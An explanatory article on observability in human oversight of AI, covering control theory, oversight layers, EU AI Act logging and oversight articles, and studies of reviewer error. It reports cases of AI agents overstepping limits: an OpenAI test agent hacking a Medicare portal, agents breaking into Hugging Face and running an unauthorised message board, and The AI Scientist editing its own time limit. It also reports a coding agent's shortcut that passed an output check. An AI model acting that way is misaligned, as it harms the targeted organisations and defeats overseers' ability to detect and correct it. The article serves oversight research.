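# Observability in human oversight of AI: what people must see to correct a system

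## What does observability mean, and why does correction depend on it?

Observability is how well an observer can infer the state of a system, including its effects, from what the observer can record. The term comes from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering machines and processes, where it has had an exact definition since 1960. It matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because companies and public bodies rely on people to catch and correct AI systems' mistakes, and the law sometimes requires this. People can correct a mistake only if they can see a trace of it while there is still time to act. They must also be able to see what the correction did, because a successful correction and a second mistake can look alike at first.

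In June 2026 an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, broke into an Australian government website, and the break-in went uncorrected for weeks because nobody noticed it. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was testing the agent internally by having it research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline drawn from government emails and text messages, dates the break-in to around 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June. After failing to get non-public data from another health body, the agent hacked into the statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after going back over "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September the company emailed a public tip address at Services Australia, the agency responsible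 for Medicare, and staff found the message almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, 88 days after the break-in.

OpenAI said that its review found no evidence of access to patient records. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that an investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had failed to detect the breach. On OpenAI's side, the agent's actions must have left a record, or the later review could not have found them, but nobody looked at that record in June, and it went unused for weeks. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company found the incident in August while searching for misaligned model activity.

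### The oversight loop

An overseer is a person whose job is to monitor an AI system and intervene when it goes wrong. An intervention is any change someone makes to correct the system, from overriding one output to retraining the model. In the oversight loop, the overseer observes the system, judges what it is doing, intervenes if necessary, and observes again to see whether the intervention worked.

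*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same cycle as a control loop, in which overseers keep adjusting what they do based on feedback about its effects. Their example is a tool that marks suspected bleeding on head scans. A radiologist monitors the tool's output and notices a false alarm, judges that it puts the patient at risk, decides to override it, and changes the report. Gaube and colleagues measure the loop's effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe.

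This loop requires observation at two points. In the Medicare case, the first observation failed, so the loop did not start. The second can also fail. Suppose a hospital responds to false alarms by making the tool less sensitive, and nobody then counts the bleeds it misses. The hospital then has no way of knowing whether the change made patients better off.

### The definition in control theory

The engineer Rudolf Kalman, in *On the General Theory of Control Systems*, defined observability for systems whose state is a short list of numbers. The state is the smallest such list that, together with any later inputs, suffices to predict the system's future behaviour. Outputs are the quantities that an observer can measure directly, such as the speed of a car, and inputs are the quantities that someone can change, such as the position of its accelerator. For a linear system that moves in steps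 and receives no inputs, two equations contain everything:

x′ = Ax
y = Cx

Here x is the state and x′ is the state one step later. The matrix A, a square table of numbers, gives the effect of each variable on every variable at the next step. The matrix C determines which variables, or combinations of them, appear in the record y. The system is completely observable if measurements of y over a finite time are enough to work out the exact value of every state variable.

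In *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, Kalman (1963) explained observability in terms of cause and effect. A system is not completely observable if its variables, perhaps after some recombination, can be split into two groups where the second affects neither the first nor the outputs. Gilbert (1963) noted that such a system therefore has modes of behaviour that nobody can determine from the available measurements.

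A short calculation shows which case applies. For a system with n variables, one stacks the rows of C, CA, CA² and so on up to CAⁿ⁻¹ into a matrix. Each row expresses one reading in terms of the starting state, from the present reading to those n − 1 steps later. The rank of the matrix is the number of rows that carry independent information. If the rank is n, the readings are enough to work out the whole starting state. If it is lower, some part of the state never affects the readings, and more readings of the same kind add nothing.

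The counterpart of observability is controllability. Adding an input u changes the first equation to x′ = Ax + Bu, and the system is completely controllable if some sequence of inputs can bring it from any state to the desired one in a finite time. The same kind of rank test applies, using the columns B, AB and so on. Kalman proved that the two properties mirror each other mathematically, so every theorem about one yields a theorem about the other. However, a system can have one property without the other.

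### A two-variable illustration

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts or videos, for each user. In this invented example, two variables, clicking and wellbeing, describe each user. Both are measured from a neutral level of zero. At each step, clicking becomes 0.9 times its previous value, and wellbeing becomes 0.95 times its previous value minus 0.1 times the previous value of clicking. The matrix A therefore has the rows (0.9, 0) and (−0.1, 0.95). The operator logs only clicking, so C is (1, 0).

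Multiplying C by A gives (0.9, 0), so the observability matrix has the rows (1, 0) and (0.9, 0). The second row is a multiple of the first, so the rank is 1. Suppose two users both start with clicking at 1, but one starts with wellbeing at 1 and the other at 0. After three steps, their wellbeing has fallen to about 0.60 and −0.26. The log has the same values for both users, 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73, so no analysis of it can reveal the fall in wellbeing or tell the two users apart.

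Clicking is a proxy metric here, an easily recorded quantity that the operator uses in place of one that is harder to record. If changes to the feed can raise or lower clicking directly, B is the column (1, 0), AB is (0.9, −0.1), and the controllability matrix has rank 2, so the operator could steer wellbeing as well. But the operator has no means of knowing the level of wellbeing, which puts it in the class that Kalman labelled completely controllable but unobservable.

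If users who feel better click very slightly more, the zero in the upper right of A becomes 0.01. CA becomes (0.9, 0.01), the rank rises to 2, and the system passes the test. An overseer can recover the starting wellbeing by taking the second reading, subtracting 0.9 times the first, and dividing by 0.01. That division multiplies every error by 100. If each reading carries an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the error in the wellbeing estimate is 0.05 × √(1 + 0.9²) / 0.01, or about 6.7. Wellbeing itself is on the order of 1, so the estimate is too noisy to be useful.

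More readings help in this second version. The best fit to ten readings reduces the error to about 0.7, but it takes nine steps to collect them. The fit also assumes that nothing else disturbs the user and that the numbers in A are exactly right. If clicking shrinks to 0.91 of its value instead of 0.9, the two-reading estimate is off by one unit for a user whose clicking is 1. So even when a system passes the rank test, we may know almost nothing about the user.

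A survey that measures wellbeing directly removes the problem. It adds the row (0, 1) to C, and if the answers have the same error of 0.05, the estimate of wellbeing does too. This also works in the original system, where the click log contained no information about wellbeing.

### Where the analogy holds and where it fails

The results that carry over to AI systems are mostly limits on what an overseer can infer. If two different states produce the same record, no method of inference can separate them, whether or not the system is linear. As in the illustration, an overseer in that position needs a different measurement, because more of the same one will not help. Noise also matters in the same way wherever the property of interest has only a weak effect on what is recorded.

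The reassuring half of the theory is much harder to apply to AI. The rank test requires the matrices A and C, and nobody has such matrices for a chatbot and the people who use it. These systems are also nonlinear, and in 1963 Kalman wrote that nothing was known about nonlinear problems of this kind. Later researchers extended the rank test to nonlinear systems that change smoothly, but Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024), in *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, note that the smoothness assumptions do not apply to language models. The dynamics also change, because companies update their models and users change their habits. Kalman found that even in a linear system, changing dynamics can make it impossible to tell from the responses to test inputs whether the system is stable.

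Text-only language models are a partial exception because their state is unusually simple. A language model reads a window of text, adds a word or part of a word, and reads the window again with the addition. Liu and colleagues treat this window as the state. They prove that someone who sees everything the model writes can reconstruct the full state once the output has filled the window, or from the start if the opening text is also visible. The result does not hold when some of the text is hidden. Providers often put a system prompt, a set of instructions that the user does not see, before the conversation, and different sequences of internal states can then produce the same words on the screen.

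The theorem offers limited reassurance because it concerns only the model's state. An overseer usually wants to know whether the text is true and how it affected the person who read it, and neither can be seen within the window.

### Seeing is one condition among four

An overseer could see everything and still fail to correct the system. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. They propose four conditions for a person to achieve this, each necessary and together sufficient.

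Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The overseer of a factory robot may need a stop button, whereas the overseer of a tool that ranks university applicants may only need to be able to disregard the ranking and report the fault. A stop button that does not work gives the overseer no causal power, and neither does a procedure in which nobody acts on the overseer's objections. Epistemic access means knowing well enough, though not necessarily perfectly, what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would do.

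Self-control is the capacity to choose any available course of action and follow through with it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone monitoring a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind will inevitably wander. Finally, fitting intentions means that the overseer wants to reduce the risks, with due regard for other interests. A racist in charge of an admissions system might have the other three qualities and use them to override high rankings of people of colour.

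Observability helps only with epistemic access. In the notation above, a new log or survey adds a row to C but does not change B, the overseer's means of acting. It also does not make a tired overseer alert or a hostile one fair. Sterz and colleagues say that a mere observer is not an effective overseer, because an observer could only watch the harm happen. Observability does not guarantee full epistemic access either. Gaube and colleagues divide successful monitoring into having the right information available, noticing it, and interpreting it correctly, and a better record secures only the first.

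Sterz and colleagues acknowledge and defend some looseness in the four conditions. How much knowledge is "sufficient" depends on the setting, and oversight can be more or less effective. The scheme is still useful when oversight fails, because it helps people identify which condition is missing. A company that responds to every failure by adding another dashboard is assuming that the missing condition is always the second.

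### Who observes, and over what span of time

No single person is likely to be able to see every kind of error, so Gaube and colleagues argue for at least three layers of oversight. In the real-time layer, overseers watch individual outputs and can halt or change them before harm occurs, as the radiologist does with one patient's report. In the systemic layer, overseers look across many cases, often over days or weeks, and make larger changes. For example, a developer who notices that the scan tool's accuracy is drifting may retrain it. In the compliance layer, overseers aim to enforce legal and contractual duties, as when a hospital's compliance officer uses patient reports to require retraining.

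The division matters because some errors are visible at one layer but not at another. Unequal treatment of two groups may not show in any single decision but may be clear across a thousand. An average can also hide one disastrous case. In the Medicare incident, nobody intervened in real time. OpenAI found the break-in by searching old runs, which amounts to systemic oversight. This was too late to stop that agent but could still inform changes to later ones.

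### Effects, comparisons and outside examination

The last step of the loop is to find out whether an intervention worked, and seeing the system's present state is not enough for that. In the original version of the illustration, the first user's wellbeing fell from 1 to 0.60 in three steps. Without clicking it would still have faded to 0.86, so clicking accounts for only 0.26 of the 0.40 fall. That 0.26 is the influence of clicking on the user, meaning the difference it makes compared with a stated alternative. The value of 0.86 is a counterfactual, which is what would have happened under a different system or input. It is easy to compute here because A is given, but nobody can observe it for a real person, who cannot both use a feed and not use it at the same time.

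A randomised experiment avoids this problem by comparing groups. The experimenter assigns people by chance to different versions of a system, which makes the groups alike on average. If the groups later differ by more than chance would produce, the difference is an effect of the version. The experiment estimates the average effect and does not show what happened to any one person. It also covers only what was measured, so an experiment that records only clicks can estimate only an effect on clicks.

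The operator of a system is usually best placed to run such experiments, but outsiders may not want to take the operator's word for the results. An audit is a structured examination of a system against a stated question or standard by someone other than the team that built it. Auditors often have only black-box access, which means they can supply inputs and see outputs but cannot inspect the code, the model's internal numbers or the company's records. Kalman showed that, for linear systems, the responses to test inputs identify only the part of the system that is both controllable and observable. An auditor who tested the first version of the invented recommender this way, with clicks as the only output, would reconstruct a one-variable system that predicted every click correctly but did not include wellbeing.

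## What does an overseer need to see, and how soon?

The equations for the invented recommender showed exactly what the click log lacked, so one survey question made wellbeing observable. Nobody can write such equations for a hospital or a hiring department. People who design oversight there have to list the ways the system could go wrong and work out which record would look different in each case. That gives nine things an overseer may need to see.

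### Nine things to see, and the errors they reveal

An overseer needs to see a system's input to tell whether an error came from bad judgement or bad data. Gaube and colleagues describe a hiring tool that transcribes recorded interviews and scores each applicant's fit for the job. Poor sound makes the transcript less accurate, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and this can lower the score. A hiring manager who sees only the score may reject someone because of a bad microphone. In their example, a warning tool therefore shows the manager the sound quality and the transcription error rate.

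Overseers need to see the whole output in the form users receive it. The tool for head CT scans produces a flag on the radiologists' worklist, a probability, a marking on the image and a pre-worded report. Someone who checks only the flags will miss mistakes in the report's wording.

Errors of omission are found among the options that the system rejected. When the scan tool moves suspected bleeds to the top of the worklist, it leaves other scans further down. A reviewer who examines only the flagged scans can count false alarms but cannot find a missed bleed. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, warns in *TechDispatch #2/2025* that a system which filters the options steers the decision even if a person formally makes it.

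If overseers can't see how uncertain a system is, a guess looks like a well-supported finding. The EDPS recommends confidence scores for this reason. These scores help only if they are calibrated, so that about 90% of the findings marked 90% certain are right. Sterz and colleagues describe a method that shows uncertainty and alternatives together. The system proposes a set of answers that contains the correct one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the decision goes through automatically. Otherwise, a person picks from the set. Restricting people to these answers made the joint decisions more accurate on certain tasks.

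An answer can also look sound while resting on the wrong evidence, so overseers need to see that evidence. If a tool marks what it reacted to on a scan, a radiologist can notice that it was a harmless calcification. For air traffic control, Gaube and colleagues propose logging the wind estimates and aircraft performance data behind each predicted flight path, so experts can trace why a prediction failed. But explanations can mislead. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments. Their accuracy fell significantly when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation.

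A record of a system's actions can show that it reached an acceptable result by an unacceptable route. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) recalls the testing of The AI Scientist, a research agent that Sakana AI introduced in 2024. When experiments ran over their time limit, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster, which the finished results alone would not have shown.

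Staff need to know which version of the software is running because it can change when nothing else does. If false alarms double in a week, the cause may be an update, a new scanner or a different mix of patients. Gaube and colleagues note that a hospital may also send scans to outside radiologists who use a different AI system. If the records mix results from the two systems, staff could miss a fault in either.

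On the day of the scan, a missed bleed looks the same as a healthy brain. Worsening symptoms or a second scan may reveal the difference later. It helps if the overseer gets this information from a source other than the system being overseen. In another of Gaube and colleagues' examples, people with diabetes who use an automated insulin pump compare its readings with signs such as shakiness or sweating, because the glucose sensor can be wrong.

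Ninth, overseers need to see the effects of their own interventions. A radiologist who overrides an alarm and never hears what happened to the patient cannot learn whether the override was right. Over many cases, staff could mistake a harmful habit of overriding for careful supervision.

### Who sees what in a radiology department

In the head-CT example, these nine things are spread across the three layers of oversight. The reporting radiologist works in the real-time layer, sees the scan, the tool's markings and its confidence, and can combine these with the referring doctor's notes. But the radiologist sees one patient at a time, often under pressure. Gaube and colleagues also mention that images sometimes fail to reach the AI server. If the screen then shows no flag, the radiologist cannot tell whether the tool found nothing or never received the scan, which in control theory terms means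 that two different states produce the same reading.

Senior radiologists, clinical safety staff and system designers make up the systemic layer. They have dashboards, tools for replaying cases, and logs that pair the AI's outputs with the clinicians' responses. They watch for shifts in the alert rate, clusters of disagreements, and odd patterns of use after an update. They can restrict or suspend the tool, but their records may lack clinical detail.

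Compliance officers and regulators rely on certification records, adverse-event reports and patients' negligence claims. They can withdraw a tool's certification, but much of their evidence arrives after someone has been harmed. The layers of oversight therefore depend on reports from one another. For example, when a radiologist reports a discrepancy that no one else has seen, the safety team can count it.

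### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, including many used in employment, education and access to essential services. It distinguishes providers, who develop a system or put it on the market, from deployers, who use it in their work. Three of its articles directly affect what overseers can see.

According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, high-risk systems must allow events to be logged automatically throughout their lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, a law firm's copy of the text, lists three purposes for these logs: identifying risks and substantial modifications, following the system after its release, and monitoring its operation. The article sets a short minimum list of data to log for remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance from their faces or other features), but otherwise doesn't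 specify which data to record. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping*, a guide for engineers, notes that there is no specific guidance on this choice.

According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 13*, a system must operate transparently enough for deployers to understand its outputs and use them appropriately, and it must come with clear instructions.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, as amended in July 2026, places the duty of human oversight first on providers, who must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system safely.

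For each of the nine items, the table lists who can see it in the head-CT example and the closest provision in the three articles.

| What must be visible | Who can see it in the head-CT example | Closest provision |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Radiologist; safety team through case replay | Article 12, monitoring of operation |
| Output | Radiologist; safety team through logs | Articles 13 and 14, interpreting output |
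| Options rejected | Safety team, if it also reviews unflagged scans | None explicit |
| Uncertainty | Radiologist, through confidence scores | Article 14, capacities and limitations |
| Sources used | Radiologist, through markings on the image | Article 14, interpretation tools |
| Actions taken | Safety team, through logs | Article 12, recording of events |
| Version running | System designers; regulators through certification records | Article 12, substantial modifications |
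| Later outcome | Safety team and regulators, through incident reports | Article 12, monitoring after release |
| Effect of the intervention | Safety team, by linking overrides to outcomes | None explicit |

The matches are loose because the articles mostly describe purposes and abilities and leave the choice of data to the provider. For instance, an overseer has a right under Article 14 to reverse an output, but no explicit right to learn what effect the reversal had.

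Article 14 also does not state what share of errors a person must catch for oversight to count as effective, how quickly they must be able to do so, or how many cases one person may supervise. Providers need to enable oversight only "as appropriate and proportionate". Gaube and colleagues point out that such criteria are hard to turn into compliance tests. The only firm number is for remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control.

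Providers and deployers have more time to work this out than the EU originally planned. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) records that an amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the requirements for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment, and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in regulated products. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish technical standards. Providers that follow the standards will be presumed to comply, so the standards may in practice settle much of what Article 14 leaves open.

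### Agents that take many steps

Unlike a scan tool, which gives its output and stops, an agent turns a goal into a plan and acts on it, often revising it along the way. Errors can enter at each stage. Passi and Singh studied what this means for oversight in a report for Data & Society, a research institute. They did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, with biologists and computer scientists who test coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on ordinary research tasks. The laboratory team runs the agents under fixed conditions, then examines the outputs and logs to learn whether the agents get the right answer and whether they work in a way that scientists would accept.

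In one task, an agent analysed how fruit flies moved while a small light turned on and off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the flies. Instead, it used a single fly with many data points to stand in for the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the final numbers fell within the permitted margin and would have passed a check of the output. The team found the shortcut when they reviewed the agent's steps. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". With a less typical fly, the same shortcut would have given a wrong answer.

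A second task shows that a well-chosen cue can expose some errors within seconds and miss others. The agent had to label whether a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air at each moment of its walk. Before trusting the labels, the researcher looked at a plot of the left and right front legs, which should move in opposite phase. If they don't, something went wrong earlier in the analysis. But the plot still looks plausible when every label is shifted by one video frame, which can happen if the agent overlooks that some programming languages count from zero and others from one.

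Passi and Singh conclude that overseers must know enough about the agent, observe enough of its actions, control its behaviour, and be able to intervene in time. In the systems they examined, developers put most effort into intervention, because a pause button is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done. But overseers need such an account to judge when to use the button.

Their evidence is a set of detailed cases, mostly from one laboratory. The cases show that an acceptable output can hide a bad method, but not how often this happens. The researchers were testing the agents and had time to examine each run, while an office worker with a deadline may not have that time.

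### Full logs or selective displays

Passi and Singh argue against showing users everything a system records, citing a study of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. To answer a trivia question about which two US cities where presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east, the agents exchanged 90 messages, leaving a log of 7,230 words. A person reading 240 words a minute would need half an hour to read it. Passi and Singh also note that the relevant records are often scattered across plans, tool calls and the agent's memory.

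They therefore advise developers to show only the cues that let a particular user recognise a failure in time to act. An expert on a high-stakes task may need detailed traces, while a novice may be better off with alerts and a short summary. They also suggest letting users click on part of an output to see the steps behind it, so that users can start from a question instead of the top of the log. They consider an agent's own explanation of its work a poor substitute because it can be incomplete or wrong.

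Selection is difficult because someone has to decide in advance which errors matter. A display built around the final averages would have hidden the substitute fly. Passi and Singh base their advice on the burden of reading logs. They do not test selective displays against full ones, so they don't show that users catch more errors with less information.

The two positions conflict less if we separate what a system stores from what it displays. Developers can later change a display to show a step it left out, but only if the system recorded that step. In line with this distinction, Passi and Singh advise organisations to insist, before adopting an agent, on access to the logs relevant to any incident, rules on how long the provider keeps them, and the right to an independent assessment. The full logs of a medical or office agent can contain a great deal of private information, but keeping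 them makes it possible to find errors that no one thought to look for.

### How soon is soon enough?

An overseer can prevent harm only if a sign appears, someone notices it, and that person decides and acts before the harm occurs. Gaube and colleagues therefore treat timeliness as part of whether information is available. The time available varies widely. A person with an insulin pump may check it several times an hour, while clinicians review the records every quarter. If a slow fault begins at a random time between those reviews and triggers no alarm, an average of six and a half weeks will pass before a clinician looks at the records.

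People need time to use information, however quickly it arrives. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, and employment advisers could override it. The EDPS reports that heavy workloads and poorly presented results kept the advisers from supervising it meaningfully. Even with enough time, reviewers may miss errors.

The operator of an AI agent can be late to discover what the agent has done. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, when it moved to contain them. There was plenty of activity to see. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported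 in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that nobody had authorised.

OpenAI, the operator, did not notice the Medicare break-in of 18 June (19 June in Australia) until August, and Services Australia, the victim, did not detect it at all. OpenAI then took at least four more weeks to tell the agency, which until then did not know it had a vulnerability to fix. For the agency, this delay had the same effect as detecting the break-in later.

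Passi and Singh recommend that organisations using agents decide in advance what counts as an incident, how people will report it, and who can demand disclosure.

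## Do people notice the errors that are put in front of them?

Human review can fail in three ways. The error may not appear in anything the reviewer sees, the reviewer may see it without recognising it, or the reviewer may recognise it and let it stand. Hidden errors are a particular problem with agents, as the fruit-fly analysis showed, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also warns against reviewing outputs alone. Most oversight experiments study the other two failures by showing people flawed advice or flawed work and recording what they do with it. Even then, it can be hard to tell missed errors from tolerated ones, since both leave the output unchanged.

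### Do overseers get it right half the time?

In *Cascade! Human in the loop shortcomings can increase the risk of failures*, Kennedy, Shukla and colleagues (2025) write that people in the loop provided "correct" oversight only about half the time. They blame the lapses mainly on people putting their organisation's goals ahead of the principles of responsible AI. They cite an experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, but that experiment measured something else.

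*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports the full results of a study whose method the same team describes in a conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The researchers first gave 528 people in Italy and Germany two tasks. In one, participants had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could. In the other, they borrowed 100 points, which grew to 300, and chose how much to pay back. The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans, while a "fair" version used neither gender nor nationality.

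Next, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each saw 12 pairs of these people and chose whom to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. About a third had no AI advice, a third had advice from the fair AI and a third had advice from the generic one. The last group's instructions included a warning that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

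Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, participants chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. They did not follow the fair AI more often than the generic one. The 55% is the closest figure to Kennedy and colleagues' "half", but it is a rate of agreement with the AI. Accepting biased advice raises that rate, so it cannot show how often people oversaw the AI correctly. The explanation about company goals comes from follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 volunteers.

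The researchers knew how each applicant had performed, so they could measure how good participants' decisions were. The table compares the average result of participants' choices with the result of always following the AI.

| | Lenders: points repaid on a loan of 100 | Recruiters: correct sums by the person hired |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 109.1 | 59.1 |
| Fair AI, actual choices | 107.2 | 59.9 |
| Fair AI, if always followed | 114.9 | 61.2 |
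| Generic AI, actual choices | 109.8 | 59.9 |
| Generic AI, if always followed | 119.8 | 64.8 |

Advice did not improve people's choices, and without it they did no better than chance. The advantage of following the AI may be overstated, because the models were trained on the same applicants who later appeared in the pairs. The researchers acknowledge that they had no separate test set.

The advice still changed who got the jobs and loans. Without AI, participants favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into a preference for men. So people who go against an AI's advice almost half the time can still pass on its bias. The participants had received a warning about this bias, so a lack of information does not explain the result.

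### Relying too much and too little

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) defines automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations. In a classic 1992 flight simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Although the cockpit instruments contradicted the advice, 75% of the pilots followed it. With a paper checklist, 25% made the same mistake.

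Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the recruiters and lenders, by contrast, showed algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject an algorithm's advice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that professional radiologists also gave AI predictions too little weight. The predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, whereas background information about the case did. The radiologists also treated the AI's view and their own as independent evidence, when both may rest on the same features of the scan. In the working-paper version, Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless these mistakes can be corrected, it is best to give each case to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI help.

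In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), people responded too weakly to AI predictions, mostly because they overestimated their own accuracy. The same people also put less effort into checking for themselves when the AI was confident. A drawback of the confidence scores that many designers recommend is therefore that the errors an AI makes with high confidence may get the least scrutiny.

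Whether people correct an error can also depend on its direction. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed teachers student work with a deliberately wrong mark. They randomly varied whether the mark was too harsh or too lenient, and whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a person. According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, more than 1,300 teachers in Greece took part. Teachers corrected lenient marks at similar rates under either label, but they were less likely to correct a harsh mark if they thought it came from an AI. This made the "grading fairness gap" 22% wider. The gap measures how far the teacher's revised mark was from the right one, not the share of errors that teachers missed.

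Everyone saw the same work, so the label caused the difference. Some teachers may have noticed that the mark was harsh and deferred to it anyway. Megalokonomou suggests that people take strictness in an AI as a sign of competence.

### Why reliable systems are hard to check

People also pay less attention when errors are rare. Psychologists use the term "vigilance decrement" for the decline in detection the longer someone watches for an infrequent signal. ThinkTech's *Overreliance on AI* describes a related problem, complacency, which develops over a longer period. Operators stop actively monitoring a system because it is usually right, and then miss its errors. An overseer who checks 20 decisions a day from a system that is wrong 1% of the time will see one error every five days on average, and will learn from the many correct decisions in between that checking is unnecessary.

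Overseers can also introduce errors. Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, of which 10 are wrong, and a person reviews them all. The reviewer notices and reverses half of the wrong decisions, but also reverses 2% of the 990 right ones. This fixes 5 errors and adds about 20, so the total rises from 10 to 25. To reduce the total, a reviewer who catches half of the errors must wrongly reverse fewer than about one in 200 correct decisions, and this limit gets stricter as the system becomes more accurate.

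Vaccaro and colleagues' (2024) meta-analysis, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, found that human-AI combinations did worse on average than the better of the human or the AI alone. Gaube and colleagues cite *Why Highly Reliable Decision Support Systems Often Lead to Suboptimal Performance* (Rieger and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that overseers both miss wrong outputs and add errors of their own. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* predicts that the gap between what human-AI teams could achieve and what they do achieve will widen as AI improves.

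These comparisons measure overall accuracy, but oversight has other purposes too. A hospital might accept several unnecessary second looks to prevent one missed bleed. Whether review is worthwhile therefore depends on how serious each kind of mistake is, as well as how many mistakes there are.

### Do better displays help?

Reviewing a coding agent's work is harder than judging a single recommendation. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports an experiment in which 36 participants completed programming tasks with an agent. The agent's output was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes had a silent defect that left it wrong even though it looked fine. The researchers recorded participants' actions, gaze and physiological signals as well as their answers. Participants who missed silent defects were often highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect,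 while others had evidence of it but misread it.

Of the last two groups, people who run the wrong test need to know which test would reveal the problem, and people who misread the result need help interpreting it.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies on how to present an agent's work. People missed small but important errors when the screen listed the agent's steps with summaries in between. The researchers then built an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With this interface, participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but there was no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Extra confidence without extra accuracy could lead people to stop checking too soon.

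Explanations of single recommendations also have a mixed record. In one of two older experiments in Gaube and colleagues' bibliography, physicians who were not specialists in reading X-rays benefited from correct AI advice with explanations. In the other, explanations did not reduce the harm that incorrect advice did to decisions about job candidates. An explanation that makes correct advice more persuasive may do the same for incorrect advice, so a fair test needs to include both.

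### How long a rare error takes to surface

Most organisations cannot check every decision. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions a day, 1% of them are wrong, and staff review a random 2%. Staff review 20 decisions a day, so the first wrong one takes 5 days, on average, to reach a reviewer. By then, the system has made about 50 errors.

If reviewers notice only half of the errors they see, the average wait doubles to 10 days and the number of errors to about 100. More generally:

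average wait in days = 1 / (decisions per day × error rate × share reviewed × share noticed)

In this case, the calculation is 1 / (1,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.5) = 10. These are averages, and luck makes a large difference. The probability that reviewers have noticed nothing after 10 days is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%. After 30 days, when the system has made about 300 errors, it is still 5%. A month without a reported error is therefore weak evidence that the system works.

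Reviewing 4% of decisions would halve the wait, as would noticing every error instead of half. But if the same staff review twice as many cases, they have half as much time for each and may notice fewer errors. The organisation could instead pick cases that are more likely to be wrong, such as those where the system is uncertain. If 5% of the selected cases are wrong, the wait falls from 10 days to 2. However, reviewers would then never see errors that the system makes with high confidence, so they would still need to check some cases at random.

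Reviewers who check 2% of decisions and notice half of the errors in them directly correct only 1% of all errors. Most of the benefit must therefore come from what staff do after an error is noticed. If its cause affects many cases, they can search for the others and repair the system instead of correcting only the case in front of them.

### Can mandatory review make a flawed system look safe?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green argued that people are unable to do what oversight policies ask of them, so the policies give false reassurance. A government agency can defend adopting a faulty or controversial algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that person. Green proposed that before adopting an algorithm, agencies should have to justify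 using one at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review.

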